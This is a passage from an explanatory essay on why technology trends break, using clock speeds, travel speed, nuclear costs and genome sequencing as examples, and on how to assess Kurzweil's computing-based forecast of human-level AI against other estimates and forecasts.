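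Intel reached 3.8 GHz in late 2004 and cancelled its planned 4 GHz version. Its desktop processors were still below 4 GHz in 2010, though IBM sold a mainframe processor that ran at 5.2 GHz. In 2024 Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts. Clock speed had risen about 60% in 20 years, whereas in the 1990s it rose that much every fifteen months. Gelsinger's transistor forecast, from the same paper, was about right, since Intel's six-core desktop processor of 2010 had 1.2 billion transistors.

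Clock speeds stalled because of heat. The power that a switching transistor uses is proportional to

C · V² · f,

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers divide every dimension and the voltage by the same factor, k. Capacitance falls by k and the transistor can switch k times faster, so its power falls by k². Since k² as many transistors now fit in the same area, each square millimetre gives off as much heat as before. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, and for three decades it made faster chips possible without making them much hotter for their size.

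Dennard scaling depended on lowering the supply voltage as transistors shrank. The threshold voltage, below which a transistor is considered off, has to fall with it. But no transistor switches off completely, and the leakage current grows roughly tenfold for each tenth of a volt taken off the threshold. By the mid-2000s, supply voltages were near one volt and engineers couldn't reduce them much further. If transistor dimensions shrink by a factor of k and everything except the voltage follows Dennard's scaling rules, power per square millimetre rises by k², so it doubles with each generation of chips.

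Gelsinger anticipated this problem. The same paper extends the trends in transistor count, chip size, voltage and clock speed to 2008 and reports that the resulting power levels would be "prohibitively large for any practical application". The Register (2001) quotes his remark that nobody wants to carry "a nuclear reactor in their laptop" onto a plane. Intel's engineers expected to solve the power problem on the way to 20 GHz. They had some precedent, since clock speeds had flattened in the mid-1980s and risen again after the industry moved to a lower-power type of transistor. In 2004, however, no comparable replacement was ready.

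The paper also described how to keep improving performance. Gelsinger cites a rule from his colleague Fred Pollack that doubling a processor's area makes it perform only about 1.4 times as well. Using the extra area for a second processor instead can nearly double performance, if the work can be split between the two. Intel began selling PC processors with two cores in 2005. Computing per dollar therefore kept improving after clock speeds stopped rising, but programs that must run one step at a time benefited much less.

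### Travel speed

The American rocket engineer G. Harry Stine published an essay called "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative" in May 1961, according to *PREDICTION* (Sullivan, 1996), a mailing-list post about naive extrapolation. In an excerpt now online as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (2011), Stine plots the highest speed people had reached over time. A runner manages 10 miles an hour and a horse 30. A train was credited with 128 in 1905, aircraft reached about 500 in the late 1930s, and one broke the sound barrier in 1947. The curve bent upward even on logarithmic paper. Stine concluded that people would travel at "near-infinite speeds by 1982" and worried that this might be too cautious.

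The curve seemed to have a good record. By Stine's account, US Air Force officers drew it in 1953 and predicted that a vehicle would reach orbital speed in late 1957 and escape the Earth soon afterwards. Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957, and the Soviet probe Luna 1 left the Earth's vicinity in January 1959. People relying on judgement had predicted much slower progress than occurred. Shortly after Sputnik, the planetarium director I. M. Levitt predicted the first trip to the Moon for about 2000.

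Eight years after Stine's essay, the crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon at about 24,800 miles an hour, and no crew has gone much faster since. In 2024, NASA's uncrewed Parker Solar Probe reached about 430,000 miles an hour, or 0.06% of the speed of light, by falling towards the Sun.

Einstein's theory of relativity had ruled out infinite speed in 1905, but the trend ended far below that limit, because of cost. A rocket's gain in speed is

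v = u · ln(m₀/m₁),

where u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass at launch and m₁ is its mass once the fuel has gone. The best chemical fuels in regular use give an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second. Ignoring air resistance and gravity, a rocket then needs to weigh 12 tonnes at launch for every tonne left at the end to gain 11.2 kilometres per second, the speed needed to escape the Earth. Doubling the final speed takes 145 tonnes, and doubling it again takes about 21,000. Few journeys are worth that. Even in the air, Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003 and had no successor.

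*STINE* (Broderick, 1997), an excerpt from a book about the Singularity, says the curves merely linked "four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". Stine had noticed that each kind of vehicle levelled off and only a new kind raised the record, much as Kurzweil says of computing. He had no candidate for the next vehicle, but he reasoned that since the curve went to infinity, a major scientific breakthrough must be coming within 20 years.

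His other curves should have made him suspicious. One of them implied that by 1981 a single person would control as much energy as the Sun produces. Such a curve, like the 1960 population forecast, must fail before a known date. But it doesn't show how long before, and a forecaster in 1953 could use it successfully for another four years.

### The cost of nuclear power

American forecasts for nuclear power were wrong in a different way, because they extended a fall in costs that hadn't happened. In a 2008 study, the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) compared the forecast and actual construction costs of 75 reactors, using figures the government's energy statisticians compiled in 1986. The costs below are in 2006 dollars per kilowatt of capacity and exclude interest.

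| Construction began | Reactors | Forecast | Actual | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $612 | $1,279 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $741 | $2,180 | 2.9 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $829 | $2,889 | 3.5 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $1,220 | $3,882 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $1,263 | $4,817 | 3.8 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $1,630 | $4,377 | 2.7 |
| All | 75 | $938 | $2,959 | 3.2 |

The utilities raised their cost forecasts by a factor of 2.7 in ten years, but actual costs rose faster. The forecasts lagged partly because reactors took so many years to build that utilities committed to new ones before they knew what the previous ones had cost.

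Early prices were also misleading, because in the 1960s manufacturers sold complete nuclear plants at fixed prices and lost money on them. The Texas Observer (1979) quotes the nuclear historians Bupp and Derian, who found that the industry kept promising savings from experience while "just the opposite happened". They also found that cost estimates were as far off for reactors ordered in the early 1970s as for much earlier ones.

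The expected savings came from the idea behind Wright's law, that costs fall as an industry builds more. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that the construction cost per kilowatt at 107 American plants rose by about 115% with each doubling of total capacity. Averaging over different designs might have hidden savings within each, so they also looked separately at the four most-built standard designs. Costs rose in all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Official guidelines for estimating the cost of new reactors nevertheless assumed a fall of about 6% per doubling. After three doublings, the cost would be 83% of the original at the assumed rate, but about ten times the original at the measured rate.

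For one standard design, Eash-Gates and colleagues traced 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings. The government's cost database attributed the increase to rapid growth in safety rules, design changes during construction and work that had to be redone. Safety rules only partly explain why the cost of the building that encloses the reactor more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Workers at recent plants have also been up to 13 times less productive than the industry expected. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* also cites shortages of large components and skilled workers, which delayed plants and so increased the interest on their debts. Such increases weren't inevitable, since Japan's construction costs were stable between 1980 and 2011.

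Farmer and Lafond, citing Cooper's *The Economics of Nuclear Reactors* (2009), write that American forecasts of reactor costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Cooper was arguing against building new reactors, but CBO's table supports the figure for the 1960s and 1970s. Cooper also found that the first estimates for a new generation of reactors, published between 2001 and 2004, were about a third of what the costs of plants finished in the 1990s would have suggested. The only two American reactors of that generation to enter service, at Vogtle in Georgia, were initially estimated at $14 billion and ended up costing about $35 billion. The UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC) found that forecasters worldwide had always expected construction costs to fall and still did, from a higher starting point.

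By the mid-1970s, data from finished plants showed that costs were rising, and extending that trend with a fitted curve would have given more accurate forecasts than the experts made.

### DNA sequencing

From 2001 to 2022, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked how much its sequencing centres spent to read a human genome. The figures fall into three periods.

| Period | Cost per genome | Time to halve |
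|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,700 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,700 to about $500 | 33 months |

The cost of sequencing a genome dropped far below the Moore's law line on NHGRI's charts from January 2008. That line shows cost halving every two years. In 2010 Physics Today reported that a genome cost less than $40,000, that the cost seemed to be falling tenfold each year, and that a conference speaker expected the $1,000 genome within a couple of years. At that rate, a genome would have cost $1,000 by 2012 and 40 cents by 2015. NHGRI's figure for late 2015 was about $1,200, which is 3,000 times the extrapolated cost.

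The steep fall came from a switch to new machines. According to NHGRI, the data up to October 2007 come from an older method that read DNA fragments in thin tubes, and the data from January 2008 come from "second-generation" machines, which read huge numbers of fragments at once. Companies had been selling these since 2005, so a forecaster could have expected a sharp drop. The forecaster should also have been wary of assuming the drop would continue at that rate, because a centre can replace its old machines only once, and the easiest improvements to the new ones would run out.

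It is less clear why progress was so slow in the following decade. A common explanation is that one company, Illumina, sold most of the world's sequencing machines and had little reason to cut prices. The timing fits, since prices began to fall again after several rivals entered the market in the early 2020s, but better machines arrived at the same time.

The current cost of sequencing a genome depends on what the price includes. Ultima Genomics (2026), which makes sequencing machines, announced in October that its latest system makes a $60 genome possible. Illumina (2026) lists $395 for materials and analysis with a new product that also covers hard-to-read regions of the genome. Human Longevity (2026) charges consumers $599, which includes an interpretation of the results. NHGRI's figures exclude identifying and interpreting a person's genetic variants, so Ultima's price is the closest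 to them in scope, but it is the company's own claim about its product.

If Ultima's figure is right, the cost has halved about every 15 months on average since 2001, including the stall. At the pace of Moore's law, it would have fallen only to about $16,000.

Extending the four steepest years gave costs that were far too low, but extending the six years before them would have given costs that were far too high. Halving every 20 months from $7.1 million gives roughly $15,000 for 2022, about 30 times the actual cost, and more than $2,000 for 2026.

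### What kinds of cause a curve can reveal

Trends can break because of a physical limit, because further progress costs more than it is worth, because regulation or demand changes, or because the measured quantity stops mattering. Most of the cases in this section involve more than one of these causes.

| Trend | Main causes | Known beforehand? | Could a fitted curve have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|
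| Clock speed | Physical limit on voltage; extra cores then made speed matter less | Yes | Only a curve of power |
| Travel speed | Cost outgrew the benefit | Yes | Only that it must fail before 1982 |
| Nuclear cost | Regulation, redesign, low productivity | Partly, by the mid-1970s | Yes |
| Sequencing cost | One-off change of machines; probably weak competition | The change of machines, yes | Only after the slowdown began |

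A trend's curve usually gives no warning that a physical limit will stop it. Clock speeds rose as smoothly in 2002 as in 1995. Forecasters can find the limit by extrapolating the other quantities that have to change along with the trend, as Gelsinger did with power. Similarly, they can tell whether the costs of continuing a trend are outgrowing the benefits by looking at what each further improvement costs and who is paying for it.

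Extrapolating a trend cannot predict a new safety rule or a change in what people want. Up-to-date data can show the effects of such changes quickly, except in industries whose products take a decade to finish. The data may not show that a measure has stopped mattering. For example, the price of sequencing a genome can keep falling after storage and interpretation have become the larger expense, and a forecaster interested in cheap diagnosis would then be tracking the wrong number.

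### Announced ends that did not come

The opposite mistake is to announce a break that doesn't happen, and people have often made it with Moore's law. In a conversation recorded by Intel (2007), Gelsinger reminded Gordon Moore that he had predicted the law's death "many, many years ago", and Moore agreed. A few years earlier, InternetNews' *Intel Co-Founder Wants to Delay ‘Forever’* had reported Moore saying that the industry's direction was unclear below 30 nanometres. In his 2001 paper, Gelsinger had likewise vouched for the law only for a decade, or until about the 30-nanometre generation.

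The obstacles behind these doubts were real. The insulating layer inside each transistor had become a few atoms thick and leaked current, so Intel changed the layer's material in 2007. Flat transistors became hard to switch off as they shrank, so manufacturers built them as upright fins, starting with Intel's 2012 chips. Light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres was too coarse to print the finest patterns directly. Intel planned, according to AnandTech, to move to 157-nanometre light and then to extreme ultraviolet. The industry abandoned 157-nanometre light and didn't use extreme ultraviolet in mass production until about 2019. In the meantime it printed each layer in several passes, and density kept rising as Intel had predicted.

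Doubters and optimists about chips both knew the physics, so knowing about an obstacle wasn't enough to predict that clock speed would stop rising while transistor density continued to grow. The two trends differed in the alternatives available to engineers. Engineers could fit more transistors into the same space by changing a material or a shape. But they had no affordable way to remove the extra heat that a much faster clock would produce in a laptop, and they could give customers more computing without one.

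Past false alarms about the end of Moore's law are weak evidence that the next one will be false, because each concerned a different obstacle and the size of atoms ultimately limits how small transistors can get. People also mean different things by Moore's law. In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it was dead while defending the price of his company's new graphics cards. Within days Gelsinger, by then Intel's chief executive, said it was alive and well. Huang was talking about cost and Gelsinger about transistor counts, and both had a commercial interest in their claims.

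### Moore's law in 2025 and 2026

The quantities that once rose together under Moore's law have now separated.

Transistor density is still increasing, but much more slowly than Moore's law predicts. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, introduced its 5-nanometre process in 2020 and began mass production of its 2-nanometre process in late 2025. (The names no longer correspond to the size of any part.) By the company's figures, the density of a chip with a typical mix of circuits rose about 30% with the 3-nanometre process and about 15% more with the 2-nanometre one. Density therefore increased about 1.5 times in a little over five years, whereas doubling every two years would have increased it more than six times. The density of logic circuits increased more than this average, but memory cells on the chip hardly shrank between the 5- and 3-nanometre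 processes.

Transistors per product have kept closer to the old pace, because manufacturers now join several chips in one package. Nvidia's main AI processor had 80 billion transistors in 2022, on one chip. Its 2026 successor, Rubin, has 336 billion on two chips, a doubling about every two years. But Moore was writing in 1965 about the cheapest way to make each component, and paying for more silicon to get more transistors doesn't make each one cheaper.

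Cost per transistor is the hardest of these to establish, because manufacturers don't publish what they charge. It fell steadily until the 28-nanometre generation of about 2012. Analysts disagree about what has happened since, and some find almost no further decline. Press reports have put the price of a 2-nanometre wafer at up to $30,000, compared with about $20,000 for a 3-nanometre one. If those prices are right and density rose by 15%, each transistor became about 30% more expensive; with that density gain, it would have become cheaper only if the wafer price had risen by less than 15%.

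Computing per dollar has improved faster than either density or cost per transistor. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the figure for AI chips was growing by about 30% a year, which means doubling in a little over two and a half years. Most of the recent gain comes from design. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in 2023 that its chips had become 1,000 times faster at running AI models in ten years, and he broke this down into factors:

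- 16 from using shorter, less precise numbers;
- 12.5 from instructions that do more work at once;
- 2 from skipping multiplications by zero;
- 2.5 from better manufacturing processes.

These figures come from a manufacturer and measure speed, not price. They apply to AI calculations, which can use imprecise numbers. Weather models that need precise numbers have gained far less. Chips also can't keep gaining speed by shortening numbers indefinitely, since they have already gone from 32 bits per number to 4, and the minimum is 1. Memory prices rose steeply from late 2025 as AI data centres bought up supply, so some people buying an ordinary computer in 2026 got less for their money than a year earlier.

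The shrinking of components drove most of the rise in Kurzweil's chart since the 1960s, but it now contributes little. The chart can keep rising for a while on design improvements alone, so anyone who extends "Moore's law" from here has to say which quantity they mean.

### Spotting a break in advance

In three of these cases, a forecaster could have found the problem without predicting any invention. Gelsinger calculated how much power the trend implied. Stine could have checked how much fuel his predicted speeds required. A utility could have compared the forecast savings with what finished reactors had cost. The sequencing trend was harder to forecast, because a forecaster could know that the switch to new machines would end but not how slowly prices would fall afterwards.

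Recent success made it more tempting to extrapolate too far. Intel in 1989 and the spaceflight experts in 1957 had been too cautious, so the next forecasts were bolder. An earlier underestimate is evidence about the forecasters' caution, but it doesn't change a limit on heat or fuel.

All of this is easier to see afterwards, and these cases are famous because the forecasts failed so badly. They aren't a random sample of technology trends, so they can't show how often trends break, or how often a warning sign appears in a trend that continues, as happened repeatedly with transistor density. Suppose that one trend in ten breaks within a decade, that a visible obstacle precedes 80% of the breaks, and that an equally visible obstacle appears in 40% of the trends that continue. Out of 100 trends, 8 would show the obstacle and break, while 36 would show it and continue. A forecaster who saw such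 an obstacle should then estimate the chance of a break at 8 in 44, or 18%. That would be reason to widen the error band and look more closely at the alternatives, but not to declare the trend over.

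## From computing power to machine intelligence

Gelsinger extrapolated the number of transistors on a processor, so anyone could check his forecast of a billion-transistor processor by counting them. Kurzweil uses a chart of calculations per dollar to predict that a machine will match human thought by 2029. He therefore also has to assume that a certain amount of computing will be enough and that everything else a mind requires will be ready in time. This assumption could be false even if computing per dollar followed his forecast exactly.

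### Kurzweil's route from price to mind

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil starts with the brain's size. He counts 100 billion neurons, gives each of them 1,000 connections, and assumes that each connection performs 200 calculations per second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

His curve reaches that amount of computing power for $1,000 in 2023. It reaches the capacity of one brain for one cent in 2037, and the capacity of ten billion brains for $1,000 in 2049.

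His 2005 range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ is for a program that does the same job as each region of the brain. He thought simulating the fine detail inside every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹.

He planned to base the software on the brain's design. Researchers could freeze a dead brain, cut it into very thin slices and record every neuron and connection. Scanners for living brains would also improve, and by 2030 billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and scan it from inside. Scientists would then work out what each of several hundred regions does and write programs to do the same. His 2005 book gives an early example, the researcher Lloyd Watts's model of the brain's hearing pathways, which could locate and identify sounds.

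The 2029 date therefore depends on three claims besides the price trend: that a computer can do whatever gives the brain its abilities, that about 10¹⁶ calculations per second are enough, and that the software will exist by the late 2020s. Of these, only the amount of computing can be compared with the chart.

### How much computing a brain does

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec instead estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose the retina because scientists understand what it does and engineers have written programs that do something similar. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.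 The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had specialized chips that did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, or 1/30 of his figure for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about 1/30 of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

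The step from the retina to the whole brain is also uncertain. Moravec scaled by volume, but his paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, which is only 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neuron count would have given 10¹², a hundred times less than his estimate.

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the most thorough later estimate. For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods, including Moravec's approach of comparing part of the brain with a program that does a similar task. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

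| Estimate | Basis | Calculations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | Switching operations in the brain | 10¹² |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Four methods | 10¹⁵ probably enough |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Connections and their speed | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Simulating detail inside neurons and connections | 10¹⁹ |

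The estimates use slightly different units, since an instruction, a calculation and an arithmetic operation aren't the same amount of work, but this matters little because the estimates differ by a factor of ten million.

### What a wrong threshold does to the date

Such a wide range looks fatal to a dated forecast, but exponential growth makes it less harmful. Let B be the calculations per second that a brain requires, P the number that a dollar buys now, M the budget in dollars and T the doubling time. The waiting time is then

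t = T · log₂(B / (P · M)).

If the true value of B is e times what the forecaster assumed, the predicted date moves later by T · log₂ e. For a factor of 100, log₂ e is 6.64, so the delay is 6.6 years if computing per dollar doubles every year and 13 years if it doubles every two years. In 2001, Kurzweil estimated a delay of about six years for a factor of 100, and a shorter delay later in the century because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking.

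His later chart puts the computing power that $1,000 could buy in 2023 at 1.35 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The next table starts from that figure and shows when $1,000 would buy computing power equal to a brain's.

| Computing a brain needs | Doubling every 16 months | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2022 | 2022 |
| 10¹⁵ | 2027 | 2029 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2031 | 2035 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2033 | 2037 |
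| 10¹⁹ | 2045 | 2055 |
| 10²¹ | 2053 | 2069 |

At the current pace of progress Kurzweil gives, computing power would take only nine years to grow from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his low and high estimates for the brain. His claim that the date is robust holds within that range, but it is weaker if the brain's ability depends on detail inside its cells, especially if progress is slow.

The budget affects the date exactly as much as the threshold does, though people argue about it much less. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, says a forecaster needs to know how much anyone is likely to pay, as well as the price of hardware, how fast that price is falling and how much hardware it takes to do a brain's work.

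Moravec's forecasts depended heavily on the budget he assumed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalls thinking in 1974 that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach 10¹² operations per second in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. He was still optimistic in the late 1970s, and *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* suggests human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". When no such project appeared, he began to ask when an ordinary laboratory could afford the machine. By the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to be powerful enough by 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s he settled on a $1,000 machine by about 2030.

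His threshold had risen 100-fold since 1974, which adds 6.6 doublings. Cutting the budget from, say, $3 billion to $1,000 adds another 21.5. In the 1974 chart, the cost of transistors fell 100-fold per decade, halving every 18 months, so 28 extra doublings take about 42 years. That moves the date from 1984 to 2026, close to his later forecast, with most of the delay coming from the smaller budget, which reflects his view of who would pay.

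### An ingredient that isn't on the chart

The formula for t gives the date when enough hardware is affordable. If a thinking machine also needs software, it arrives on the later of the hardware and software dates. Suppose the hardware is ready in 2031 and the software in 2060. A hundredfold error in the threshold could then move the hardware date by nine years without changing when the machine arrives. If nobody ever develops the software, the machine never arrives. Exponential growth reduces the effect of errors in estimating the growing quantity, but not the effect of leaving out another requirement.

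Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought in the 1970s that computers were already powerful enough for machine intelligence and that the field lacked ideas. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought McCarthy's computers were about a million times too slow.

Hardware has since passed many of the thresholds, but this has not shown whether enough computing power leads to machine intelligence. Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to reach his figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2010. Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ in 2011, and China's Tianhe-2 passed 3 × 10¹⁶ in 2013. Neither could hold a conversation, because nobody had a program that would enable them to.

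Moravec argued that the missing software would come partly from faster hardware. He observed that AI programs tended to improve as fast as researchers got faster computers. At a million instructions per second, a vision program could follow a white line. At ten million it could follow complex grey patches, and at 100 million it could follow a road. Faster machines also changed how people wrote the programs. Early software for reading printed text relied on handmade descriptions of letter shapes, but at around 100 million instructions per second, programs appeared that learned the shapes from examples. The argument extrapolates from a few tasks that 1990s machines could do to everything a person can do, but later evidence could test its proposed mechanism.

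### The objection of Allen and Greaves

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves, a computer scientist, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that Kurzweil's 2045 date was far too early. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* reconstructs their case as an argument by elimination. Human-level AI needs software, which could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045.

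They doubted that scientists would understand the brain in time mainly because of what they called the complexity brake. As researchers learn more about a natural system, they usually need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step becomes harder. Important discoveries also come irregularly, so this kind of progress doesn't double on a schedule. For example, neuroscientists had to revise what they thought they knew when they found that the adult brain can reorganise itself.

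Duplicating a brain doesn't avoid the difficulty. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their comparison with a bird, whose flight can't be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone because the builder also has to know how the parts work together. They thought AI research was also far from building a mind from scratch and subject to the same brake. *Existential risk from AI* reprints a passage in which they wrote, "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can’t create the software".

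In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book whose title he was mocking. Kurzweil said he wrote the book specifically to answer such criticisms, including the claims that "software is stuck in the mud" and that the brain is too complicated.

In the book, Kurzweil argued that the brain's initial design is no more complicated than software people already write, because the genome describes that design. Human DNA holds about 800 million bytes, but so much of it repeats that it compresses to between 30 and 100 million, less than Microsoft Word. He accepted that experience then makes the brain about a billion times more complex. But he argued that much of its structure repeats, like the basic circuit of the cerebellum, which the genome describes once and the growing brain copies billions of times.

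The biologist PZ Myers had attacked this argument the year before in Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). He argued that DNA starts a long process of development, and each stage adds information. Myers compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel chip and concludes that this number limits the complexity of every program the chip will run.

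Myers is right that we can't infer how hard the brain is to understand from the genome's size. Even if a short program for a mind exists, finding it may be extremely difficult, since a program of 50 million bytes is one of 2^400,000,000 possible programs of that length. But Kurzweil's figures suggest that a fairly compact starting design can become a mind by learning, which is useful to an engineer who has a good way to make machines learn.

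Kurzweil also denied that software improves slowly, citing an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a speedup of roughly 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better methods for about 43,000. The example shows that software can improve faster than hardware, but planners already knew what would count as a correct answer. Allen and Greaves were talking about software that nobody knew how to specify.

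AI Impacts found their case hard to judge for a similar reason. Their case included no measure of how fast brain science or AI was advancing or how far each had to go, and when the remaining distance is unknown, slow progress doesn't rule out reaching the goal by a given year.

### How capable machines arrived

Fifteen years later, Allen and Greaves look right about the brain. Scientists published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, but nobody has yet built a program that reproduces all of the worm's behaviour from it. The founder of the European Union's Human Brain Project said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years, but the project ended in 2023 without one. Kurzweil expected models of every brain region to be ready by the late 2020s, which now looks far too optimistic.

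AI depends less on that understanding than they thought. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, which are loosely inspired by neurons but don't copy the brain. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers. During training, it predicts the next word in a piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct word more likely. After trillions of words, developers train the model further on problems whose answers they can check. This training doesn't require anyone to know how people understand a sentence, and developers still understand only part of how their own models do it. Yet it produced the models behind METR's rising curve.

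Kurzweil called copying the brain the most compelling route to machine intelligence, but in his 2001 essay he also proposed training large neural networks. He predicted that computers would learn to read by the 2010s and then read all the world's literature. He deserves some credit for that, although he based his schedule for the software on brain scanning.

Moravec's mechanism did better than either side's account of the brain. After a program mastered Go without studying human games, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a decade earlier it was far from obvious that known methods would work so well with faster computers and more data. He added that he didn't know how many more human abilities machines would master with a few more orders of magnitude of processing power.

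Growth in computing drove this progress, but falling prices account for only a small part of that growth. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while computing per dollar has grown about 30% a year. Over ten years, training computing would increase about 3.4 million times at 4.5-fold a year, and computing per dollar would increase about 14 times at 30% a year. Measured in doublings, cheaper chips account for about a sixth of the increase in training computing. Most of the rest came from higher spending. Epoch AI found that spending on the most expensive training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

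Kurzweil's chart therefore tracked an important quantity, but not the most important one. His model includes rising expenditure, but his dates assume a budget of $1,000. A company that spends $100 million can buy 100,000 times as much computing, equal to 16.6 doublings, or 22 years of progress at his current pace. But spending can't keep growing 2.4-fold a year for long, because at that rate a training run that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost about $630 billion in 2033.

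Software has improved measurably as well. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy at predicting text had halved about every eight months since 2012. This is the type of measure AI Impacts had found lacking in the 2011 argument, and it supports Kurzweil on the pace of software progress. It doesn't show how accurately a model must predict text to match a person.

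Comparing GPT-4 with the human brain shows how wide that gap can be. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain performing Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second completes about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Epoch AI's estimate, 20 times as many. GPT-4 knew more facts than any person, but its METR time horizon was only a few minutes. Either the brain does much more than 10¹⁵ operations per second, or it learns far more from each one, or GPT-4 lacked something that more computing alone would have supplied only slowly. Models have since improved greatly through more computing and new training methods, which makes it hard to tell which explanation is correct.

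The 2011 exchange isn't settled, because Allen and Greaves were arguing about 2045. Machine intelligence may still need something that today's methods can't supply. But Allen and Greaves ruled out building a mind from scratch because they thought AI research was making little progress and needed a deep theory of cognition first. Research has since come a long way without such a theory, so their argument by elimination has lost most of its force.

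### What other forecasters expect

Kurzweil's 2029 date was once an outlier. Other forecasts have moved closer to it, but they are forecasts of different events.

Metaculus, a website where the public predicts future events, has two well-known questions on when general AI will arrive. In its list of questions on AGI (July 2026), the median date for "weakly general AI" was 23 August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters. To meet that definition, a single system must pass a Turing test, answer questions about ambiguous sentences, do well at school mathematics and learn an old video game. For the "first general AI system", the median was October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters. That system must pass a two-hour Turing test against expert judges, score highly on exam questions and programming problems, and be able to assemble a model car from instructions.

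The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as outperforming a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year for AGI is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Because the 2050 date depends on that assumption, the expert forecasts imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%).

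| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Turing test and three narrower tests | August 2028 |
| Kurzweil | A demanding Turing test | 2029 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Two-hour Turing test, exams, programming, a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Beating top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2047, if before 2100 |
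| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The event Kurzweil predicted is most similar to those on Metaculus. A machine could pass his test by talking like a person and still do legal work less well than the top 10% of lawyers, so the predictions of 2029 and 2050 could both be right.

Small differences in wording can also change the answers greatly. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by the time it takes to deploy machines across the economy, but both questions asked when automation would be feasible and told respondents to ignore adoption. Because an occupation is made up of tasks, a machine that could do every task could do every job. Most of the 69-year gap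 therefore probably reflects the wording of the questions.

The experts may also be too slow to revise their forecasts. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But those benchmarks measure progress on tests, and a professional's job includes much that no benchmark covers.

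### More code without as much more software

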